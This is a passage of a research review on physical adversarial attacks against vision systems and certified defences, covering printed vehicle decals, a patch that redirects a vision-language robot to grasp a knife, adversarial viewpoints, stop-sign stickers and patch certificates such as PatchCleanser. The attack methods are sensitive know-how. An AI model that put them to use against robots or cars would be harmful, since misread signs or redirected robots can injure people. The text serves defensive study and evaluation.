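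Using a single decal for all vehicles and heights lowered this attacker's success rate more than the limits on printing did. On 24 views from nearly overhead, decals each designed for one view succeeded every time, with or without those limits. The single decal succeeded in 58.3% of those views without the limits and 41.7% with them. The result for the single-view decals is an upper bound, since the team tested each on the same picture it was designed for.

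### From the simulation to the printed object

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the measured-colour decal at small scale and stuck it on two die-cast model cars. They photographed the cars with and without the decal from distances that matched a drone's view. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range of heights. RetinaNet found the car in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

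Zero successes in 21 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, at 95% confidence. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1%, so the test can't distinguish a decal that works as simulated from one that doesn't work at all. Even if the simulation were exactly right, all 21 trials would fail about 7% of the time. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, which makes even the 13.3% limit optimistic. The decal succeeded once, in a close-up that fell outside the range of heights. A conclusive test would need around a hundred pairs, by the paper's estimate.

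The physical test also did not cover the study's main result, which concerns segmentation, because the segmentation model recognised the toy cars properly in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, too few for a test. The experiment with real ink instead tested a detector on which the pattern had barely beaten the plain marking in simulation. It is still unknown whether measured colours help against segmentation models outside the simulator.

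Huang and colleagues used measured colours in a working attack on robot models. These models take a camera image and a spoken or written instruction, produce intermediate steps such as a box around the object to grasp, and then move the arm. A printed patch on the table is meant to change those steps so that a robot told to pick up a carrot picks up a knife.

To predict how the patch would look to the camera, they printed a board of reference colours, photographed it in real conditions, and trained a small neural network to map each requested colour to the colour the camera recorded. The network has three inputs, three outputs and fewer than 400 parameters. During design, every version of the patch passes through this network, and a geometric transformation then places it on the table as the camera would see it. Random variations, as in EOT, account for what the calibration misses.

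A photograph of the board captures the light in the room and the camera's treatment of colour, as well as the ink and paper that a scan of a chart captures in the aerial study. But the attacker must have been able to take such photographs beforehand, which the threat model in *TRAP* explicitly allows. An attacker who has never seen the robot's workplace would have to guess the colours or use a wide range of random ones.

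In 15 trials with a patch 20 centimetres square, the attack redirected at least one reasoning step in 13, and the robot carried out the whole attack in 5. A larger patch, used as a tablecloth with objects standing on it, succeeded fully in 19 of 50 trials, and a smoother version that looked more like an ordinary picture succeeded in 17 of 50. In simulation the success rate against the same robot model was 75.8%, but the tasks were different and the patches did not have to look natural, so printing accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

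It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the colour calibration. Huang and colleagues call it critical, and their pictures show that a simulated patch looks much more like the printed one with calibration than without. But the pictures don't show how much calibration helps the attack. Measuring that would require printing a patch designed without calibration and running the same trials with it.

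## Limits on viewpoint, placement and appearance

A change of viewpoint can itself be an attack, as well as an obstacle that a printed pattern must survive. Most image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, which show buses upright and from the front or side. A model may misidentify an ordinary bus seen from below, even with no pattern on it.

### Unaltered objects from unusual angles

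*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested how an object's pose affects classification, using detailed computer models of 30 vehicles and street objects. A renderer drew each object on a plain background, with three numbers setting its position and three its rotation. The classifier Inception v3 labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when objects were shown from ordinary angles and distances. When poses were chosen at random from the whole range, it was right 3.09% of the time for the median object.

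That range included upside-down objects and objects so distant that they filled little of the picture, so the 3% accuracy is not an estimate of accuracy on real roads. In a more informative test, the team started from poses that the classifier got right and varied one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values of each. The smallest rotation found to cause an error was typically 8° to 10°, depending on the axis, and a finer search could have found smaller ones.

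Poses that Inception v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled an older classifier, AlexNet, 99.9% of the time. This is little evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The 75.5% rate for YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, is more informative.

Retraining AlexNet on misclassified poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on new poses of the same objects to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the improvement was mostly specific to the 30 objects used in retraining.

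To search for bad angles on a real object, an evaluator needs some way to picture it from any side. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, used a neural radiance field, a network that learns from about a hundred photographs of an object and then draws it from new angles. Their method looks for a distribution p of viewpoints v that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p), with v drawn from p

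Here R(v) is the rendered image, L is the error of the model f when the correct answer is y, and H is the entropy of p, which grows as the viewpoints spread out. Rewarding spread is useful because nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed angle, so a region of bad angles is more useful than a single one. A flaw in the reconstruction is also unlikely to fool the model across a whole region. The search needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a black-box model.

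The researchers tested two classifiers on 100 computer-modelled objects, which let them check each bad angle on the original model as well as on the reconstruction. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier misclassified.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Views used to build the reconstruction | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the allowed range | 54% | 48% |
| Views drawn from the learned distribution | 89% | 82% |
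| Centre of that distribution, reconstruction | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of that distribution, original object | 91% | 88% |

The team repeated the search on eight real objects and filmed each with a camera held near the computed angle. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe, and none for the eighth, an orange. Alcorn and colleagues had also found that classifiers are far more reliable on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every angle.

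Dong and colleagues then ran 40 classifiers on 10,000 pictures from bad angles. Most scored 70% to 80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on the bad angles. The search for those angles had targeted only ResNet-50, so an attack designed for each model would probably have lowered the scores further. All 40 are image classifiers from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the larger models now in use that answer questions about pictures.

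### Training on the worst angles

In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the search as a defence, alternating between finding bad viewpoints for 900 computer-modelled objects, nine from each of 100 classes, and training the classifier on pictures from those viewpoints. The search kept up to 15 clusters of viewpoints per object, because a classifier trained against a single cluster tends to learn only that one. The table gives accuracy on bad views of objects that were not used in training.

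| Training pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Also common views of the 900 objects | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Also random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Also worst-case views | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within half a point. Unlike Alcorn and colleagues' retraining, this training carried over to new objects, probably because the network saw nine examples of each class rather than one.

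The gains on real images were much smaller. On videos of five kinds of everyday object, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.2%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. The network may have learned to handle rendered pictures in particular, or there may have been fewer viewpoint errors to fix because nobody had searched those photographs for the worst angle. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations. A buyer who sees only the 50-point gain on rendered views would expect too much improvement on real images.

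### Average view, worst view and a fixed route

"Robust to viewpoint" can therefore mean several things. Let e(v) be 1 if the model errs from viewpoint v, and 0 otherwise. An average-case claim is that E[e(v)] stays within a limit for a stated distribution of viewpoints. A worst-case claim is that e(v) = 0 for every v in a stated range. A fixed-route claim is about the system's decision after a camera passes through viewpoints v₁, v₂, …, vₙ in order.

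ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views, but for 98 of the 100 objects the search found a view of the reconstruction that fooled the model, so a worst-case claim over that range could hold for at most two objects. Proving such a claim requires a certificate. An extended version of the training study, Ruan, Dong and colleagues' *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds one that covers a limited radius of viewpoint change.

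Which robustness claim matters depends on who controls the viewing angle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lets the attacker choose any pose for every input. This describes a person holding an object up to a camera quite well. But an attacker can't reposition a bus for each frame, and bad angles at the roadside occur mostly by chance. The worst angle may also be one that no car ever encounters. But a car whose route enters a range of bad angles may stay in it for many frames, even if the average error is low.

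### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of a fixed pattern along a route in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They aimed to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, using changes that a passer-by would take for vandalism.

Their method resembles EOT, but adds real photographs of the sign at various distances and angles to the simulated variations. A mask limits the changes to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, they first let the optimiser alter the whole sign under a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, which showed where changes most affected the classifier's output. They then shaped the mask like graffiti over those areas and recomputed the pattern inside it, with a non-printability penalty to favour colours a printer can reproduce.

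The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built themselves. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one other layer, and classifies 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN is a larger network for German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and is 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. For the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone mounted in a car, starting about 250 feet from the sign and driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's chosen label and classified the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

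| Pattern | Classifier | Intended answer | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | not reported |
| Stickers forming "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
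| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers worked from one of the five positions at 5 feet, two of the three at 10 feet, and all seven at 15 feet or more. This is the opposite of what the argument from distance would predict, at least up to 40 feet. The team suspected that some of the failures occurred because the stickers didn't line up with the regions computed for them. A hurried attacker would be likely to make the same mistake.

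In the drive-by tests, a person cropped every frame to the sign by hand before the classifier saw it. A car that took a majority vote over those frames would have misread the sign, but Lu and colleagues objected that cropping to the sign's edges and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which a drive-by test is mainly supposed to vary. Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops. With these, the abstract stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Careful cropping therefore explains part of the targeted success rate but little of the overall misclassification rate.

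Stickers on household objects also worked against Inception v3, a much larger network. It classified a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14. The attack is evidently not limited to tiny networks. None of these tests included a detector or a braking rule, so they don't show what a car on sale would do.

### The same attack on other classifiers

Later papers on traffic signs kept testing on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner examined whether those two networks were typical. They trained both, a third traffic-sign network, CNN-STN, and five general-purpose networks on American and German traffic-sign data, and designed a separate attack for each.

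On digital images, LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, and the general-purpose networks were much harder. MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted the attacks best. This ranking is tentative because the digital comparison used only one stop sign and one speed limit sign per dataset.

They then printed the altered stop signs for the three traffic-sign networks, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested each network on an "inconspicuous" pattern, which the optimiser kept faint, compact and close to grey, and a "visible" one with looser limits. The table gives the share of trials in which the network gave the intended wrong answer.

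| Network | Training data | Inconspicuous | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

Attack success against the same small network fell from 100% to 1.7% when only the training data changed. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect the difference is due to dataset size, since the American set has about 6,800 images and the German one about 52,000. Eykholt and colleagues had fooled GTSRB-CNN, trained on its usual German data, in 87.5% of frames, but here it gave the attacker's intended answer less than 5% of the time. The attacks differ, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that attack success on one small classifier is a poor guide to success on another.

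A low figure in this table is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because it counts only cases where the network gave the answer the attacker wanted. A network that read the stop sign as some third sign would score 0%. The team did not print signs for the general-purpose networks, so the apparent advantage of those networks comes only from digital tests.

### One texture along a moving camera's path

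Eykholt and colleagues tested their attack by driving straight toward a sign. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the texture is on an object that people handle while the camera also moves. The attack targets video models that name the action in a clip or predict the next action, and a world model, which predicts future frames.

A path is a record of where a flat texture fixed to some surface would appear in each frame of a clip, and which parts of it a hand or another object would hide. Paths were recorded for several hundred clips. The attacker, who has full access to the model, designs one texture using a set of training clips and their paths, and has no control afterwards.

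A change to the texture that helps the attack on one clip may hurt it on another, so the team designed the texture in two stages. They first looked for a texture that moves the model's internal descriptions of all the clips away from the clean descriptions and towards a common region. They then adjusted it to cause wrong answers. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong on clips not used in the design, with a plain black texture of the same size as a control.

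| Model | Task | Black texture | Designed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2-L | predict next action | 3.3% | 26.1% |
| V-JEPA2.1-B | predict next action | 5.0% | 67.1% |
| AVT-B | predict next action | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| V-JEPA2-L | name the action | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE-B | name the action | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2 | name the action | 2.9% | 25.7% |

The designed texture raised the squared error of the world model's predicted frames to 2.8 times its normal level, while the black texture raised it to 1.1 times. More than half of the apparent success against VideoMAE-B comes from blocking part of the view.

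Designing for the path made most of the difference. When the team optimised the texture at a fixed spot in the centre of the picture, average success on next-action prediction fell from 41.1% to 6.6%. They also separated the effect of new scenes from the effect of new paths, using 74 clips per condition:

| | Path used in the design | New path |
|---|---|---|
| Scene used in the design | 40.5% | 31.5% |
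| New scene | 43.2% | 28.8% |

New scenes made little difference to attack success, but new camera paths lowered it by 9 to 14 points. A single clip changes the result by more than a point, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the direction is the same in both rows. An evaluation that reuses the attacker's camera paths will overstate the threat, even if every scene is new.

The team also printed the textures and filmed them on real objects. Against V-JEPA2-L, the attack succeeded 32.1% of the time when the model predicted the next action and 28.2% when it named the action. Pasting the texture into real footage digitally gave similar rates of 32.4% and 25.8%, so printing seems to have barely weakened the attack. A texture designed with ordinary EOT over the same recorded paths did nearly as well in print, at 28.6% and 23.1%. The printed tests compare each clip with a separate recording that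 had a white patch in the same place. Some answers would change between two takes of the same action even without the texture, so the texture may not account for all of the 32.1%.

### What a person would accept

Almost any sign becomes unreadable under enough paint, so papers usually add a limit on appearance. Gilmer and colleagues sort these limits into five classes, listed here roughly from tightest to loosest.

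| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | a given input, altered so that no person can tell | none that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving change | a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that viewers must still enjoy |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to a person | a disguise worn past security guards |
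| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | a spam advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | anything | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The classification treats physical construction of the attack as a separate requirement that can apply in any row. The stop-sign stickers are closest to the second or third row, because the attacker starts from a given sign, a driver should still read it as "stop", and the marks should pass for ordinary graffiti.

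Researchers rarely measure suspicion directly. They usually use area instead, assuming that a smaller patch attracts less notice. But Eykholt and colleagues' poster covered the entire sign and looked like a slightly faded one, while their stickers covered much less and were obvious at a glance. A limit on area would therefore allow the stickers and rule out the poster, even though the poster was less noticeable.

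Another approach is to make the pattern look like something that belongs there. Wang and colleagues note that the total variation penalty also makes a pattern more plausible, since natural images are mostly smooth. They also describe camouflage textures, which cover a whole object as clothing or vehicle paint does and so keep working on curved surfaces, where a flat patch often fails. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) instead puts dots on the camera's lens and leaves the object alone, which requires access to the camera.

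Attacks that must look natural are usually weaker. In the aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues, requiring the decal to resemble a cargo marking was one of the limits that together weakened the attack. In Pavlitska and colleagues' printed tests, the visible pattern did at least as well as the inconspicuous one on all six networks, averaging 51% against 26%. However, the optimiser ran for more than twice as long on the visible patterns, so the looser limits may not explain the whole difference.

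Whether people would notice any of these patterns is mostly guesswork. Eykholt and colleagues write that most people would not find their graffiti suspicious, but report no test of this. Pavlitska and colleagues use "inconspicuous" to describe the optimiser's settings. Xia and colleagues asked people to watch their clips, but only to confirm that the action was still recognisable. A viewer can recognise that someone is pouring a drink and still find the disc on the jug strange. Gilmer and colleagues write that noticing depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search, so a useful test would have to copy the conditions of the street or the checkpoint.

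### When nobody is watching

All limits on appearance are open to the objection that there may be nobody watching. A phone thief, for example, can hold anything up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about a face-recognition gate, where the attacker needs a believable disguise only if guards are nearby. A defence tested only against natural-looking patches would therefore be untested against the wider range of attacks that are possible when nobody is watching.

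Even a person who notices an altered sign may do nothing. Eykholt and colleagues chose to imitate graffiti because they thought most people expect it on the street and ignore it. How soon someone removes a sticker therefore matters more than whether anyone notices it, and an attacker who wants to cause one crash at one junction needs it to stay up for only an hour.

Some deployments have observers who can intervene. A guard at a staffed door can stop a visitor in strange patterned glasses, and may also compare the visitor's face with the photograph the system returns. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a sensible attacker at such a door would choose a good prosthetic mask that fools both the guard and the camera. The guard therefore changes which attack is best, and testing with patterned glasses would miss the more likely one.

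A defender who leaves garish patterns out of the tests is relying on a person to catch them, which makes that person part of the defence. The defender should state who is watching and how quickly they would act. Without such a person, the tests should include patterns of any appearance. An attack claim, by contrast, is stronger if the pattern also goes unnoticed.

Even when nobody is there to notice the attack, a person shown the image must still be able to read the original sign, because a test of the classifier needs a correct answer. If the attacker covers a stop sign completely with a picture of a speed limit sign, "speed limit" is a fair reading, and no classifier could do better from the image alone. Viewers in Xia and colleagues' study checked that signs were legible. This requirement does not limit how odd the sign may look.

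## Mathematical guarantees against patches and camera movement

A certificate covers every pattern in a stated set, regardless of what the pattern looks like. In patch certificates, the attacker usually picks one square region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and fills it with any pixel values, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker may know everything about the model and the defence.

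### Hiding the patch

If defenders knew where the patch was, they could cover it and classify the rest of the image, and the attacker's pixels would have no effect. Because the location is unknown, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) try every one in *Minority Reports Defense*. To defend a 28 by 28 pixel picture of a handwritten digit against patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels, they slide a blank 7 by 7 square across it one pixel at a time and classify all 22 × 22 = 484 covered versions. The square is two pixels wider than the largest patch, so it hides the patch completely in a block of 3 by 3 neighbouring positions.

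In the simplest version, each 3 by 3 block of positions votes for a class if its nine predictions agree, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes are for one class, the defence returns that class. If two classes receive votes, it raises an alarm. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every prediction in which any part of the patch is visible. If every block votes for the correct class on the clean picture, then wherever the patch goes, there is at least one block whose predictions the attacker can't change, and it still votes correctly. The defence therefore returns the correct class or, if another class also receives a vote, raises the alarm.

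The full version accepts a vote when a block's average confidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces abstentions, so more images can be certified, but it also causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, results ranged from 92.4% accuracy on clean images with 43.8% certified to 78.8% accuracy with 77.6% certified, depending on the settings.

An attacker may still be able to trigger the alarm, which is a problem for a car with no human driver to take over. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, wanted a defence that always returns an answer. They use a set of masks chosen so that, for every possible patch position, at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the masks are spaced s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least

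m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel picture (2% of its area) and six mask positions in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. There are 36 of them, and each hides about 8% of the picture. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer, and take each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify again. If all these predictions match the first mask's answer, return it.
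3. If no dissenting answer survives step 2, return the most common answer from step 1.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 ÷ 2 = 666 pairs to check. If all are correct, no patch of the stated size can change the output.

To see why, let M be a mask that hides the patch. Under M, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier is right. If all the answers in step 1 agree, they must therefore be correct. Step 2 can't return a wrong answer, because every second mask would have to give that same answer, and M, which is one of them, hides the patch and gives the correct one. If the most common answer in step 3 were wrong, M's correct answer would have differed from it and been checked in step 2. Since M already hides the patch, adding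 any second mask would have given the same correct answer, and step 2 would have returned it.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so the defence can be applied to the best classifier available. Xiang and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer that scored 84.8% on ImageNet without the defence. With the defence, it scored 83.9% on clean images, and they certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Each image took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and the certified share fell to 44.3%.

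### Counting votes from narrow strips

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Patterned eyeglass frames have fooled models that use smoothing designed for norm-bounded changes. Instead of adding noise, Levine and Feizi blank out everything except one vertical strip of the image, s pixels wide. The classifier then votes for a class or abstains. It does this for every position of the strip, wrapping around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide produces w sets of votes.

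A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips. In each of them the attacker can at worst remove a vote from the correct class c and give one to a rival c′, which shrinks the lead by two. The output is therefore safe if the vote counts n satisfy

n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2(m + s − 1), for every other class c′

with one extra vote needed against any rival that would win a tie. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 strips if they are 4 pixels wide. The correct class then needs a lead of 16. A result of 25 votes to 7 is enough, but 23 to 9 is not. Levine and Feizi also tried small square blocks in place of strips, where the patch touches (m + s − 1)² blocks, but strips gave more certificates.

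Ordinary randomized smoothing has to estimate the vote from a random sample, so its guarantee holds only with high confidence. Here there are few enough strips to classify them all, so the guarantee is exact.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences at equal patch sizes:

| | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: clean | certified | ImageNet, 2% patch: clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from strips | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
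| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

A narrow strip of a photograph rarely contains enough information to tell a thousand classes apart, but a picture with two masks on it usually does. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made voting considerably more accurate and cut its running time to two to five times that of an ordinary network.

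### Newer results, and the trouble with traffic signs

PatchCleanser is still the standard comparison, and *CertMask* (2025), a newer masking defence, treats it as the state of the art. Some recent work proves a weaker guarantee for more images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the model's five highest-ranked answers for 69.6% of images with a 1% patch and 64.0% with a 3% patch. This may be enough for a photo search, but a car has to act on one reading of a sign.

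*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant recent result for roads. It applied PatchCleanser to cropped pictures of German traffic signs, with patches of up to 2.4% of the crop. Without the defence, a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled 99.2% of clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8% of the signs. The masks caused this because speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, whereas a dog is still recognisable with two grey squares over it. In a smaller network, masks at the border of the picture caused errors about 3% of the time, and the four central masks 50% to 59% of the time. For that network, PatchCleanser could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

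They then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. The proof still holds because it makes no assumption about how the classifier was trained. The certified share rose to 60.0% for ResNet-50, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The retrained network has to rely more on what is visible around the masks, and it is unclear how well this works on signs from other countries.

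Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with digital patches, and the defended ResNet-50 still classified 85.7% correctly. By the inequality for robust accuracy, its true robust accuracy lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper end is probably too high, because the attack targeted the undefended network and used one random location per picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found a similar gap for defences that raise an alarm, all of which withstood actual patch attacks more often than their certificates guaranteed.

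Object detectors are harder to certify because they must find each object as well as name it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) addresses patches that make a detector miss an object. It runs an ordinary detector on many masked versions of the picture, with masks designed to remove the patch whatever its shape, size or location, and then checks for each object whether any attack in the threat model could hide it. A 2025 review, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, reports that this raised certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. The guarantee does not cover a patch that makes the detector report a stop sign where there is none. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that list everything in a picture but do not locate the objects.

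### From a share of the picture to a sticker on a sign

Certificates give the patch size as a share of the picture, while an attacker's sticker has a size in centimetres. A flat object of width W, facing the camera at distance d, appears

fW ÷ d

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Take a square sticker 0.5 m wide, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The sticker is 500 ÷ d pixels wide. A 2% patch of this frame has 41,472 pixels, which is a square about 204 pixels wide. The sticker fits inside it only if d is at least 500 ÷ 204, or about 2.5 m.

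Many systems first cut out the sign and pass only that crop to a classifier. If the sign is a square 0.9 m wide and the crop fits it exactly, the sticker fills (0.5 ÷ 0.9)² of the crop, or 31%. Moving the camera away shrinks the sign and the sticker equally, so this share stays the same.

| Distance | Sticker width | Share of the whole frame | Share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 250 pixels | 3.0% | 31% |
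| 2.5 m | 200 pixels | 1.9% | 31% |
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 0.12% | 31% |
| 40 m | 12.5 pixels | 0.008% | 31% |

The same "2% certificate" therefore covers this sticker at almost every useful distance in one system and at no distance in the other. On the crop, 2% corresponds to a sticker 13 cm wide, and the 2.4% that Saxena and colleagues tested corresponds to one about 14 cm wide.

The whole-frame figure also doesn't ensure that an image gets a certificate, even when the sticker is within the certified size. The set of masks has to hide a 204-pixel patch wherever it appears. Beyond 4.4 m the sign itself is less than 204 pixels wide, so at least one mask hides it entirely. The classifier can't read the sign under that mask, so the condition on pairs of masks fails. Cropping loosely around the sign has the same problem. To bring the sticker down to 2%, the crop would have to be about 3.5 m wide,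 and in a 224-pixel picture the sign would then be 57 pixels across, narrower than the 64-pixel masks.

Voting can't certify the tight crop either. The sticker spans 56% of the crop's width, so it touches more than half of the strips, and the winning class would need a lead larger than the total number of strips. Masking has no such limit, but Xiang and colleagues certified only 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering a quarter of the picture. The content of those images is more spread out than the content of a sign.

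### What the patch proofs assume

The size limit is one of several assumptions that a physical attacker may violate. Most published figures are for one square patch. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square. Their method must check combinations of 2K masks to handle K patches, so computation grows quickly with K. A certificate for one small square does not cover the best-known attacks on stop signs, which used several stickers or a poster over the whole sign.

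The defender has to choose the number and maximum size of the patches in advance, as *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) points out. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar objection to certificates based on voting, citing medical images, where damaged areas can be irregular, overlapping or scattered. A cautious defender can overestimate the patch size, which barely affects accuracy on clean images but lowers the certified share.

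Each certificate also covers only one image, and checking it requires the clean version and its correct label, which a car on the road does not have. The 62.1% for ImageNet is an estimate of how often the defence will hold on similar images, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this limitation by certifying images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

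A series of images can help the defender. If a car takes a majority vote over ten frames and the clean versions of six of them meet the condition, the vote is correct whatever the sticker looks like. The certified share for separate photographs is not enough to calculate how often this happens, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. The proof requires the attacked and clean pictures to be identical once a mask hides the patch. A real sticker can violate this assumption. A raised edge can cast a shadow on the sign, and a shiny surface can cause glare in the lens. If the sticker is very bright, the camera may shorten its exposure and darken the whole picture. Blur, resizing and image compression also spread the sticker's pixels slightly past its edge. A larger mask can cover a few pixels of blur, but it can't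 correct a change in exposure. When anything outside the mask changes, the classifier may well still be right, but the certificate no longer proves it. Attacks that shine light on the scene or interfere with the sensor are outside the threat model.

Within these limits, the proofs rule out attacks that tests could miss, because they hold against any content inside the area. The defender does not need to know which colours a printer can reproduce, how the ink looks at dusk or how the pattern is distorted when seen from the side, since every such variation is another set of pixel values in the same region. Even a screen that shows a new pattern for each frame is covered. In the aerial study, a badly tuned attack made one model look more robust than it was. This can't happen with a certificate, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. However, the guarantee is stricter than a defender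 against physical attacks needs. Some of the images that fail the check may be vulnerable only to patterns that nobody can print, or to none at all.

### Certificates for a moving camera

A patch certificate doesn't cover changes in viewpoint. To certify robustness to such a change, a defender has to know what the camera would see from the new position. Ruan and colleagues note that a single photograph doesn't contain this information, because surfaces hidden from one angle come into view at another.

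Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, supplied the missing information with a dense 3D scan. They simulated a room 3 m square with one of 20 objects on a table, recorded as coloured points 2.5 mm apart, from which a computer can draw the view from any position. Their defence classifies the views from many slightly shifted camera positions and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the typical size of the random shifts, p₁ the share of views that give the top answer, and p₂ the share that give the runner-up. The answer stays the same for any camera movement along the tested direction that is smaller than

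(σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 10 cm and a split of 90% to 10%, the limit is 12.8 cm. The idea is that a small movement of the camera only slightly changes which views the random shifts produce, so a clear winner remains the winner.

Hu and colleagues estimated the shares from 1,000 random shifts per image, so their guarantee holds with 99% confidence. They certified 81.7% of test images for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. For turns of up to 2.5° to the left or right, they certified 96.7% with the better of their two networks. Each experiment moved or turned the camera in only one way at a time. They also tried the smoothing on a real robot arm, with movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5°, but without certificates. Smoothing raised worst-case accuracy over ten tested positions by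 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

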